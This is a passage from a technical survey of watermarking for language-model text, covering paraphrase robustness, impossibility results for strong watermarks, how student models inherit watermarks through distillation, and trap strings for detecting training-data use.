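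$$D_{i,j}=\min\begin{cases}D_{i-1,j}+8\\ D_{i,j-1}+8\\ D_{i-1,j-1}+d(b_i,s_j)\end{cases}$$

Here $D_{i,j}$ is the lowest total penalty for aligning the first $i$ blocks of one sequence with the first $j$ of the other, and $d$ counts the bits that differ. Skipping a block adds 8, the same as getting all its bits wrong. An extra sentence therefore adds one skip instead of misaligning every block after it. The detector compares the result with the penalties for random bits and keeps the best score.

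The next table shows the share of texts that Li, Qu and colleagues detected after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. PMark is another recent sentence-level scheme. BookSum contains texts about books, and C4 is a collection of web pages.

| Scheme | OPT-1.3B, BookSum | OPT-1.3B, C4 | Qwen3-1.7B, BookSum | Qwen3-1.7B, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
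| SynthID-Text | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| SemStamp | 17.0% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| PMark | 29.2% | 26.4% | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| AliMark | 60.2% | 36.0% | 48.2% | 29.2% |

AliMark's lead depends on generating many candidates for each sentence. With 64 candidates, it detected 66.6 percent of the paraphrased BookSum texts at a false positive rate of 5 percent. With 8, it detected 29.6 percent, slightly fewer than PMark's 33.0 percent. Generating dozens of sentences and discarding all but one takes a lot of computation for a chatbot with millions of users, even though the candidates can share some of it. The chatbot also can't show a sentence word by word while it is still choosing among candidates. The effect on perplexity was negligible.

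The table's zeros for the green list should be read with caution. Hou and colleagues still detected 82 percent of green-list texts after Pegasus, a milder paraphraser, reworded web news from OPT-1.3B. Li, Qu and colleagues report 1 percent for the same paraphraser and similar text. A longer context window could explain part of this gap. The table is therefore better evidence for how the sentence-level schemes rank than for how badly word-level watermarks fare. The paraphrasers are also old, and a current chatbot may remove more or less of the watermark than they do.

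Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, shift a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a secret direction as it writes. To test a text, they run it through the same model and look for traces of the shift in the activations. Their detector withstood paraphrasing by DIPPER better than the green list did, especially on freely written news. It was slightly less accurate when they also paraphrased the human texts, and it needs full access to the model.

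### Can any watermark survive every rewrite?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two premises:

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a new answer to the prompt is at least as good as the marked one.
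- **Moving between good answers.** The attacker can make random changes that have some minimum chance of preserving quality. A long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to any other, and within a practical number of steps the result no longer depends on the starting text.

In the proof, an attacker makes random changes to the text one at a time and rejects any that lower its quality. Eventually, the text is almost independent of the original answer and therefore of the key. The detector then flags it about as often as it flags unmarked text, whatever the scheme. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which scheme the provider used.

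The number of steps depends on how quickly the series loses its memory of the start, which mathematicians call mixing. To come within a distance $\epsilon$ of complete independence takes at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon}$$

steps. The number $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much memory each step preserves, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run probability of the rarest good answer. If $g$ is very close to 1, the attack is possible in theory but takes too long in practice.

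The theorem guarantees only that the answer keeps its quality, not its meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, a different essay that would earn the same grade counts as a success. That standard is reasonable for a student who just needs to hand something in, but not for someone who wants to keep a particular argument or story. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a prompt with one correct answer allows no changes, but it also leaves no room for a watermark.

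They tested the idea on three schemes with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list and from 8.2 to 1.5 for the version with one fixed list. GPT-4's comparisons of the texts before and after, on a scale from −1 to 1, favored the originals by less than 0.1.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, dispute both premises. To test whether a text loses its connection to the original as it is altered, they started with two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. Llama 3.1 70B identified the source in almost 99 percent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the rest, so the altered texts had not become independent of their starting points. This undermines the proof's argument for how a watermark can be removed,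 but it doesn't show that the watermark survives, because a text can keep its plot or examples long after it has lost the pattern in its word choices.

The evidence against the first premise is more direct. People compared 795 altered texts with the originals, and the automatic judge that best matched their verdicts, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77 percent. Errors add up over hundreds of steps, so an attacker who relies on such a judge ends up with worse text. The attacks removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases, averaged over three watermarks and seven ways of altering text. The success rate fell to about 10 percent after human reviewers excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

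Success rates varied widely around these averages. After the human review, one combination still succeeded in almost half of all cases, and several never did. The reviewers were ten volunteers, who read at most 20 texts per combination. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a mark as removed only when the score fell to within two standard deviations of the unmarked average. A detector with a stricter threshold would miss more marked texts. Both teams acknowledge that better models should make better judges, so the quality premise will probably become easier to meet.

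It is harder to settle whether small changes can connect all good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* bit by bit. Many of the versions in between would be incoherent, so an attacker who rejects every bad version could never get from one story to the other. Larger changes might skip the incoherent versions. An attacker also needs to reach only one good answer without the watermark, not every good answer, so the theorem's premises are sufficient for removal but not necessary.

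### Guarantees against a limited number of edits

Proofs of robustness avoid the theorem by limiting what the editor may do. For the green list, counting tokens is enough to prove that the watermark withstands a certain number of replacements. In the original experiments, texts of about 200 tokens had 159 or 160 green ones on average, and the detector needed 129. With a window of one, replacing a token lowers the green count by at most two, so a text with 159 green tokens is still detected after any 15 replacements. If the replacements are random, the dilution formula allows about 60 before the average score drops below 4. The guaranteed number is much lower because it has to hold for the worst possible choice of edits.

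Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, construct a watermark that is undetectable without the key, in the sense of Christ and colleagues, and prove that it survives when someone inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the tokens. Earlier proofs were more limited. For example, the long key sequence of Kuditipudi and colleagues is proven to tolerate a constant fraction of replacements, but once insertions and deletions are allowed, that fraction shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer.

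Insertions and deletions are difficult to handle because they shift the position of every later token. Golowich and Moitra handle this by making each token point to a numbered place in a secret codeword, instead of supplying the next symbol. Deleting a token then removes one piece of information, and the other tokens still point to the right places. The codeword has enough redundancy to correct for the missing and false pieces.

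The proof requires a standard type of cryptographic assumption, a vocabulary that grows with the desired level of security, and text whose average entropy per token is at least a fixed share of the maximum. Predictable prose and code may have too little entropy. The tolerated "constant fraction" is only guaranteed not to shrink toward zero as texts get longer, so it could be far smaller than the share of words an ordinary editor changes.

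This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because Golowich and Moitra limit the number of edits, while Zhang and colleagues allow any number as long as the text's quality holds up. A paraphrase that replaces most of the words can fall outside Golowich and Moitra's guarantee, even if every sentence keeps its meaning. They see robust marks as a tool for texts whose editors are honest or in a hurry, since a determined opponent with enough resources could train an unmarked model.

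## How a model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark

During training, a model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and a watermark changes those patterns. A model trained on watermarked answers can therefore pick up part of the watermark, even if its developer doesn't know about it.

### Why a single key makes the pattern learnable

At each position in the training text, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Suppose that in some situation one word comes next in a share $f$ of the examples and another word in the rest. If the student gives the first word a probability of $q$, its average loss is

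$$L(q)=-f\ln q-(1-f)\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q=f$. Training therefore pulls the student's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, whatever caused those frequencies.

Suppose "gray" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50 percent after "cold and", and the key in Aaronson's scheme gives them the numbers 0.8 and 0.4. When words are equally likely, the program picks the one with the larger number, so it writes "gray". The key gives the same two numbers whenever "cold and" comes up again, even in an answer to a different user, so the program writes "gray" every time. Each word would be picked half the time on average over all possible keys, but a provider keeps one key for a long time. The student therefore learns a split of 100 to 0, instead of the 50 to 50 it would have learned from unmarked text.

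In real text, the teacher's probabilities also depend on what came before the context window, so the two words are not always equally likely. This weakens the pattern, but the same word is still chosen across a wide range of probabilities. For example, if the keyed numbers are 0.8 for "gray" and 0.4 for the other word, the teacher still picks "gray" whenever its probability is at least 20 percent.

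A watermark can therefore be distortion-free for someone reading a single answer and still be learnable. "Gray" may be a good word in that answer, but the training set may contain the same choice hundreds of times. Repeated context masking, which uses the key only once per window, doesn't prevent this because its usual form starts afresh with every answer. *TextSeal* (Sander and colleagues) treats the repeated choice of the same token as a flaw within a single answer, but the student learns from that repetition across the whole training set.

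A green list leaves a weaker pattern at most windows. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, two equally likely words have the same color about half the time, and their split stays at 50 to 50. When their colors differ, the split becomes 88 to 12 in favor of the green word.

The student has to learn each window separately. The hash function makes the numbers for "cold and" unrelated to those for "cold but", so training on one doesn't help the student learn the other. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 windows of one token, 2.5 billion of two and about 6 quintillion of four. Real text contains only a small fraction of these, but a longer window still means fewer examples of each in the same amount of training text.

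### Which watermarks a student learns

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to teach student models to produce watermarked text. They wanted open models that would do this on their own, since anyone who downloads a model can switch off a watermark added by a separate program. They had Llama 2 7B generate 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each, about 164 million tokens in all. They then trained a second copy of the model on these passages for one pass and had it generate 200-token texts with ordinary random sampling.

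The table gives the median p-values for the teacher's texts and for the student's. The last column is the AUC for telling the student's texts from human ones. The green lists use γ = 0.25.

| Watermark | Teacher | Student | Student's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, fixed, δ = 2 | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ | 1.00 |
| Green list, window of 1, δ = 2 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 1.00 |
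| Green list, window of 1, δ = 1 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Green list, window of 2, δ = 2 | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Aaronson, window of 2 | $1\times10^{-75}$ | $3\times10^{-17}$ | 0.98 |
| Aaronson, window of 3 | $5\times10^{-73}$ | 0.006 | 0.88 |
| Aaronson, window of 4 | $4\times10^{-72}$ | 0.3 | 0.65 |

The student learned the fixed green list completely, since there was only one list to learn. Each additional token in the window made the watermark much harder to learn, although it remained about as easy to detect in the teacher's texts. With a window of two, Aaronson's scheme left a far stronger mark in the student than the green list did, as one would expect given its 100 to 0 split.

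Students also learned the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses a long key sequence and no context window. If every text starts at the same place in the sequence, the tenth token always gets the same keyed numbers, so the student can learn a preference for each position. Even with 256 possible starting places, the AUC was 0.97.

In Gu and colleagues' tests, the student's watermark grew stronger as the training text increased from 5 million to 164 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off. Even 5 million tokens left some signal. In a variant where the student copied the teacher's full marked probabilities rather than its finished texts, training five times as long cut the median p-value for the green list with a window of two from 0.1 to 0.012. The student doesn't have to resemble the teacher. Pythia 1.4B, which is smaller than the teacher and has a different vocabulary, reached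 a p-value of $3\times10^{-14}$ after training on texts with Aaronson's mark and a window of two.

Mixing keys makes learning harder. When Gu and colleagues marked half of the passages with one key and half with another, the student's median p-value for Aaronson's scheme rose from $3\times10^{-17}$ to about 0.003 for each key. In the example of two equally likely words, the two keys favor the same word in only half of the windows, and in the rest the student sees each word equally often. TextSeal's second key interferes less with learning because the program uses it for only a tenth of the tokens, which keeps the split at 90 to 10 or more uneven. If a provider spread its requests evenly over 64 keys, the average split would be only about 55 to 45. Schemes that rotate among many keys, such as Mistral's, should therefore be harder for a student to learn, which also makes them less useful for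 detecting that a model was trained on watermarked text.

Lowering the temperature weakens an ordinary watermark but strengthens a learned one. The student's probabilities already include the watermark's preference for certain tokens, and a lower temperature exaggerates that preference. When the student with Aaronson's watermark and a window of two always picked its most likely token, its median p-value fell from about $10^{-15}$ to $2\times10^{-22}$.

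Learned watermarks can also mislead people who use a detector to trace a text's source. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model that readily answers harmful questions, on watermarked answers from the much more cautious Llama 2-Chat 7B. After training, Alpaca still answered 71 percent of a set of harmful questions, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 when tested for Llama 2-Chat's watermark. A company could therefore be blamed for text its own model would have refused to write. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can show that a machine wrote a text, but should not be used to decide which company's model is responsible.

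### Testing a suspect model

A student model's watermark can be too weak to detect in one short text but easy to detect across many. For example, a text with a p-value of 0.1 scores 1.28 standard deviations above chance. If 25 such texts contained no repeated text, their combined score would be about 6.4 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value below one in a billion.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, built a test on this principle. They took the term "radioactive" from earlier work on images that leave a detectable trace in any classifier trained on them. In their example, Alice runs a chatbot that watermarks its answers, and she suspects that Bob trained a model on them.

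Alice's model was Llama-2-chat-7B. Sander and colleagues prompted it with a few example instructions and answers to generate 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens in total. The watermark used a green list with γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a window size of two. Bob's model was Llama-1-7B, which Meta had pretrained on different data. The researchers fine-tuned it on six mixtures in which 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the pairs were watermarked. The watermarked pairs had no significant effect on its benchmark scores.

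Alice's chances depend on what she can access. If Bob's model is open, she can run any text through it and see its predictions. If it is closed, she sees only its answers. She may also have saved the answers that Bob collected, or she may not know which ones he used.

| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has the training text | $p<10^{-30}$ with 1% marked | $p<10^{-10}$ with 1% marked |
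| Alice does not have it | $p<10^{-5}$ with 5% marked | $p<10^{-5}$ only with about 10% marked or more |

The bottom row is more realistic, since Bob can use several accounts or buy the data from someone else. Even there, the watermark could be detected in an open model when only one in twenty of its training answers came from Alice. These figures are averages over different batches of test text. Sander and colleagues trained only one student on each mixture because of the cost, so the results don't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

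Alice's test can give strong evidence even when Bob used only a small share of the text in it. With 5 percent of Bob's training data watermarked and an open model, the average p-value was about $10^{-6}$ when Bob had used 0.1 percent of the text in the test, and $10^{-16}$ when he had used 5 percent. Without a watermark, Alice could only check whether Bob's model predicts her saved answers unusually well compared with new ones. That worked only when Bob had used more than about 2 percent of her saved answers.

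For an open model, the test works as follows:

1. Alice takes marked text from her own chatbot, of the kind that she thinks Bob used. It doesn't have to be the same text.
2. She feeds it to Bob's model and notes the token that the model considers most likely at each position. The model writes nothing itself.
3. At each position, she uses her key and the preceding tokens of her own text to rebuild the green list, and checks whether the predicted token is on it.
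4. She counts each combination of window and predicted token only once, and skips any window that has already appeared earlier in the text.
5. She compares the number of green predictions with the binomial distribution, as for an ordinary text.

The text she feeds in matters because Bob's model can have learned the pattern only for windows that appeared in its training data. Marked text from the same chatbot contains many of these windows. An arbitrary text would contain fewer, and its other windows would add only noise.

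The test can detect very small effects because it scores many tokens. In the main experiments, Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions. By chance, 56,250 of them would be green on average, with a standard deviation of about 205. A rise in the green share from 25 to 25.4 percent is therefore enough for a p-value of 1 in 100,000.

With a closed model, Alice has to ask it questions and score its answers. She counts only tokens whose windows are common in her chatbot's marked text. In a test where 1 percent of the training data was marked and Alice knew which part, this filter lowered the p-value from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$ after 75,000 tokens. The main closed-model test needed about 10,000 questions and 1.5 million tokens of answers, of which 600,000 were left to score.

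### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

Window length matters more than the choice between a green list and Aaronson's scheme. In another experiment, Sander and colleagues trained Llama-1-7B entirely on watermarked continuations of Wikipedia articles and scored 30,000 tokens of its answers.

| Window | Green list | Aaronson's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $10^{-43.7}$ | $10^{-47.2}$ |
| 2 tokens | $10^{-10.2}$ | $10^{-18.4}$ |
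| 4 tokens | $10^{-1.4}$ | $10^{-2.8}$ |

The watermark was about equally easy to detect in the training texts at all three window lengths. A longer window therefore makes the watermark only slightly harder to detect in unedited text, but much harder to detect in a model trained on it. This is a problem for tracing models trained on real chatbots' answers, because the published version of SynthID-Text uses a window of four tokens.

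The trace is also stronger when the student fits its training data more closely. With all of the instruction data marked and 10,000 predictions scored, the average p-value was $10^{-21}$ after one pass through the data and $10^{-33}$ after three. Raising the learning rate tenfold, so that each training step changes the weights more, lowered the p-value from $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$. Many developers save memory by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices, called adapters. Training this way gave a weaker result of $10^{-11}$. The sizes of the teacher and the student made almost no difference.

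The rest of the training set also affects how strongly the model picks up the watermark. With a tenth of the data marked, the p-value was $10^{-15}$ when the rest was unmarked text from the same chatbot and $10^{-32}$ when people had written the rest. Sander and colleagues suspect that human text shares fewer phrases with the marked answers. Unmarked answers from the same chatbot contain many of the same windows with their natural continuations, which would partly counteract what the model learns from the marked text.

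Finally, the provider has to test the right language or subject. A student trained on marked English text had a p-value below $10^{-50}$ when it continued English articles. In four other languages, the p-values ranged from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 60 million. A provider who doesn't know which language or subject to test can try several and combine the p-values.

### How an innocent model can fail the test

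A language model readily repeats what it has just read, and in this test it reads watermarked text. Sander and colleagues give the example of a text that contains the sentence "The weather is nice" twice. Suppose that "nice" is green after "weather is". After the second "The weather is", any competent model will predict "nice", because it can copy the word from the first sentence. This green prediction is not evidence that the model was trained on watermarked text. With a closed model, the same problem arises when an answer repeats part of a watermarked question.

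The error is very large if nobody corrects it. Sander and colleagues tested a student that had trained only on unmarked text, for which a sound test should give an average p-value of 0.5. Even when they counted each combination of window and token only once, scoring the student's answers to marked questions gave an average below $10^{-30}$, which would look like overwhelming proof against an innocent developer. In the open-model test, the average was 0.053. Skipping every window that the model had already seen in the question or earlier in the text raised the averages to 0.42 and 0.46.

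The test can also wrongly flag models that weren't trained on the watermarked text, because they favor the same words as the teacher. A key that happens to favor common English phrases is a bigger problem when testing models than when testing a single text. Every model trained on a lot of English tends to use those phrases, so the key can wrongly give high scores to many models, and testing more of them doesn't average out the error.

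The remedy is again to screen keys on unmarked text before using them. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer, then checked the false positive rate of the best one on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider can't do this for answers it has already published, because they carry the old key. It can still run its test on models that certainly weren't trained on those answers and see how they score.

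Even a correct positive result shows only that the model trained on marked text, not that the developer meant to use it. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who secretly use ChatGPT to do their tasks, and marked answers are now also spreading across the web. A faint trace is therefore weak evidence of deliberate copying, but a strong trace in a single specialized subject is harder to explain as an accident.

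### Detecting unauthorized distillation

Companies worry most about distillation of their reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. A competitor who collects enough of these solutions can train a much smaller model to solve similar problems.

In the *TextSeal* experiments, Sander and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model into Qwen2.5-3B, using about 2,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems per watermark and a window of three tokens. Aaronson's scheme, TextSeal and SynthID-Text all left a clear trace in the student model. TextSeal's p-value was $2\times10^{-84}$, falling to $4\times10^{-110}$ when the test gave more weight to positions where the model had more choice. When every scheme had the same number of solutions, Aaronson's left the strongest trace. This was the easiest setting for the provider, which had open access to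 the student and the exact solutions used to train it.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, also from Meta, studied the hardest setting, in which the provider sees only the suspect's answers and doesn't know what it trained on. They first looked inside the student to find out what the watermark had changed. They trained one copy of a model on marked solutions and another on unmarked solutions to the same problems. Let $a$ be the change in the first copy's weights and $b$ the change in the second's, each written as one long list of numbers. Subtracting from $a$ the part that points in the direction of $b$ leaves the effect of the watermark:

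$$w=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b.$$

Moving the student's weights a short way along $w$ removed the trace, but it was still detectable after a much larger move along $b$, the direction of the task. The trace therefore has its own direction in the weights, largely separate from what the student learned about mathematics.

A provider without access to the weights can't compute this direction, so Chang and colleagues estimate it from text. They use a small model not trained on the teacher's text as a probe, and calculate how its weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. They do this for the suspect's answers and for the teacher's answers to the same questions, generated under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used in public. If the suspect learned from the teacher's marked text, the direction calculated from its answers should be more similar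 to the one for the real key than to those for the decoys.

At first, every key looks similar to the suspect because all the answers are about mathematics and written in the same style, which is the problem of shared preferences again. Chang and colleagues remove this similarity by collecting answers from 43 innocent models, finding the 100 directions in which these vary most, and subtracting them from everything. They then rank the real key among the decoys by the similarity that remains. If $c$ of the 999 decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is $(c+1)/1000$, as in the test for the long key sequence. For an innocent model, the real key is one more random key, so it ranks first once in a thousand times. As before, this guarantee holds on average over keys.

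Chang and colleagues distilled the DeepSeek model into 24 kinds of student model, with 50 students of each kind for every window length. The table compares their test with the 2024 test for closed models, both at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Window | 2024 test | Test with decoy keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 29% | 79% |
| 2 tokens | 12% | 66% |
| 3 tokens | 1.3% | 45% |

The new test seems to work better because it doesn't need exact windows from the training text to reappear in the answers. The gap was also large when the teacher wrote at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, with a window of three and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the new test detected 51 percent of the students, while the old one detected 2 percent. The new test also worked with Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text and a green list. It flagged none of the 50 students in a control group trained on unmarked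 solutions.

The new test mostly misses students that failed to learn mathematics. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that a copier can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. That is true of the students they tested, but the old test detected some of the students that failed to learn. With a window of one, the old test detected 88 percent of the students based on Gemma-2-2B, while the new test detected 7 percent. Providers could therefore run both tests if they adjust the threshold to account for testing twice.

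The other conditions are harder to meet. With a window of three and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the new test did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training solutions were marked. When three quarters were marked, it detected over 90 percent of the student models. Sander and colleagues had detected a closed model with only a tenth of its data marked, but they used far more training text, a shorter window and a strong green list, and they trained all of the student's weights. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, larger adapters raised the detection rate from 16 to 100 percent.

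The provider also has to guess which subject the student model was trained on. When the test questions came from the same collection as the training problems, but with different instructions to the model, the provider identified 83 percent of the students. The rate fell to 38 percent with another collection of competition problems and to 10 percent with simple school problems. With programming questions or ordinary conversation, it was close to chance. A negative result therefore clears a model only for the subject tested.

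### Whether further training erases the mark

Gu and colleagues found that student models lost their learned watermark after more fine-tuning on ordinary web text. Sander and colleagues found that further training weakened the watermark but left it detectable. They trained a student on data that was one-tenth watermarked, then on conversations written by people, and the p-value of their watermark test rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. One reason for the difference is that Gu and colleagues tested short texts the student wrote, while Sander and colleagues had access to the model and scored its predictions on text chosen to reveal the watermark.

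Chang and colleagues tested the same students in two ways, from their answers alone and with access to the models. After further training on unmarked reasoning examples, the test on answers detected only 1 percent of the students, with a window of three and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The test with model access still detected 95 percent, though it used the original training solutions, which a provider usually doesn't have. So the watermark can vanish from a model's answers but leave a clear trace in its weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples, barely changed the results of either test. Compressing the model also made little difference, as long as it remained usable.

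A developer who wants to avoid detection can also train a student in ways that lose the mark. Some researchers therefore put the evidence somewhere other than the choice of individual tokens. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher's reasoning before releasing it, so that students inherit a signature the provider can detect with almost no false alarms. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, use a habit in how the model interacts with users as the mark. The provider later questions the suspect model, and another language model judges whether the suspect has the same habit.

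Dang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection*, use the key to choose among synonyms, leaving names and dates unchanged. Their detection rate was 98.2 percent for the original model's text and 72.8 percent for text from an imitator model trained on it. Their detector is a neural network that learned from examples, so its false positive rate has to be measured, which makes it harder to defend in a dispute than a test with a known error rate.

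## Marks placed in datasets to prove they were used in training

The owner of a news archive or a set of test questions can put a mark into the public version before a developer's crawler collects it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) notes that mapmakers and dictionary editors used to include invented streets or made-up words to expose anyone who copied their work. But training mixes the marked documents with billions of others, so the owner needs a statistical test to tell whether a model learned from them.

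The first such tests were for images. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "radioactivity" in *Radioactive data*, where they changed pictures so slightly that people wouldn't notice. Their test for whether a model had trained on the marked pictures gave p-values below 0.0001 when only 1 percent of the training pictures carried the mark. Text is harder to mark because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount.

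### One published mark among many possible ones

Suppose an owner writes down 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, adds it to every document and keeps the other 999 private. Later, the owner measures a suspect model's loss on all 1,000 strings. A model that wasn't trained on the documents may still have a lower loss on some strings than on others, for instance because one resembles computer code. But because the owner picked the published string at random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss under such a model. If it has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1/1,000. If other strings have an equal or lower loss, the p-value rises, as in the test with decoy keys.

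This argument requires only that the published mark was chosen at random from the candidates, not a theory of how language models work. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) applied it to language models. A rank among 1,000 candidates can't give a p-value below 1/1,000, so when the published mark has a lower loss than every other candidate, the paper reports how many standard deviations its loss is below the candidates' average. Converting that figure into a smaller p-value assumes that the losses are normally distributed, which is only roughly true.

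Ordinary membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular text that has no mark. A low loss on a news article may mean that the model trained on it, or that the article is predictable. To tell the two apart, the tester needs similar articles that certainly weren't in the training set. Articles published after the training meet that requirement, but they mention newer events and names, so a difference in loss may come from those instead of from training.

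Comparing the originals with rephrased versions isn't a fair test of whether a dataset was used in training, because language models tend to prefer machine-written text. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, trained a simple classifier that looks only at which words occur. On four of five benchmarks, it separated human originals from machine rephrasings with an AUC above 0.8. It did no better than chance at separating two rephrasings made with different watermark keys, so those can be compared fairly.

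Membership inference can also fail to detect anything. Meeus and colleagues tried two methods on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The methods had reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on other models, but on CroissantLLM they scored 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than guessing.

### Random strings and look-alike characters

In the simplest design, the owner adds the same random string to the end of every document. Wei and colleagues trained small models from scratch, mostly on 100 million tokens, to see what makes such a string detectable. Marking more documents lowered the model's loss on the string, but going beyond about 200 documents helped little. Longer strings also helped, because the test averages the loss over all the string's characters, which reduces chance variation. If the characters' losses were independent, an 80-character string would have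 half the noise of a 20-character one.

The second design is invisible to readers. It replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", which a computer stores as different characters. For each word, the owner randomly chooses which letters to replace and makes the same replacements wherever the word occurs. This breaks common words into rare pieces, so that "have", for example, turns from one token into three or four. The mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. When several owners used look-alikes, their marks weakened one another because the model had already been trained on most of the possible spellings. Random strings didn't have this problem.

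A mark is harder to detect when the training set is larger, but larger models retain it better. With 256 marked documents, increasing the training set to 12 billion tokens made the mark harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly affected detection in one with 410 million.

To study a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used random strings that were already on the web. Programmers often paste hashes, which are long codes of random-looking characters, into online forums. The researchers collected frequent ones from the public training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and compared the model's loss on each with its loss on freshly generated codes. They estimate that a code must occur about 90 times to be detected reliably at a false positive rate of 5 percent. One code of 128 characters stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences,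 while codes of 32 characters gave strong results only after more than 100. Two long codes with many occurrences gave weak results because most of the copies were in the same document. Spreading a mark over many documents should therefore make it easier to detect.

Both marks are easy to remove once a developer looks for them. A short program can turn look-alike letters back into ordinary ones. Look-alike letters also interfere with search engines and other software that reads the text. When Rastogi and colleagues put them into the questions of TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, Llama-3 8B's score fell from 68.9 to 44.3 percent.

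### Repeated trap sentences

A passage of ordinary-looking text is less conspicuous than a random string. Meeus and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate such passages, called traps, each 25, 50 or 100 tokens long. They inserted them at random places in 7,500 public-domain books, giving each book its own trap, repeated up to 1,000 times. The training data for CroissantLLM included these books, and the model was trained on them twice.

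They then compared the model's loss on each trap with Llama 2's, to correct for traps that were easy to predict anyway. The table gives the AUC for telling these traps from similar ones they never inserted.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best result is weak evidence about a single book. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.75 would find only about 8 percent of the traps at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The traps also take up a lot of space, since a thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, more than the 98,000 in the average book in the experiment. Traps worked better the less predictable they were, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for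 the least.

BLOOM needed far fewer copies, probably because it has 135 times as many parameters and was trained on about an eighth as much text. Random codes are also less predictable than sentences, which should make them easier to detect.

Meeus and colleagues suggest hiding traps on web pages, since no author would visibly repeat the same paragraph a thousand times. When they put a trap in an invisible part of a page, a crawler of the kind Common Crawl uses to build its public web archive collected it. Deduplication, in which developers remove repeated text before training, is a larger risk. Traps survive the removal of duplicate documents, but not of duplicate passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to prevent accidental removal, but notes that someone looking for traps could still remove them.

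### Rephrasing the documents with a watermarking model

An owner can also mark the whole text instead of adding something to it. In STAMP, the method of Rastogi and colleagues, a language model rephrases each document several times with a green-list watermark, using a different key each time. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. To test a model, the owner computes its perplexity on every version and takes the difference for each document $i$:

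$$d_i=\mathrm{PPL}(\text{public}_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{PPL}(\text{private}_{i,j}),\qquad t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}.$$

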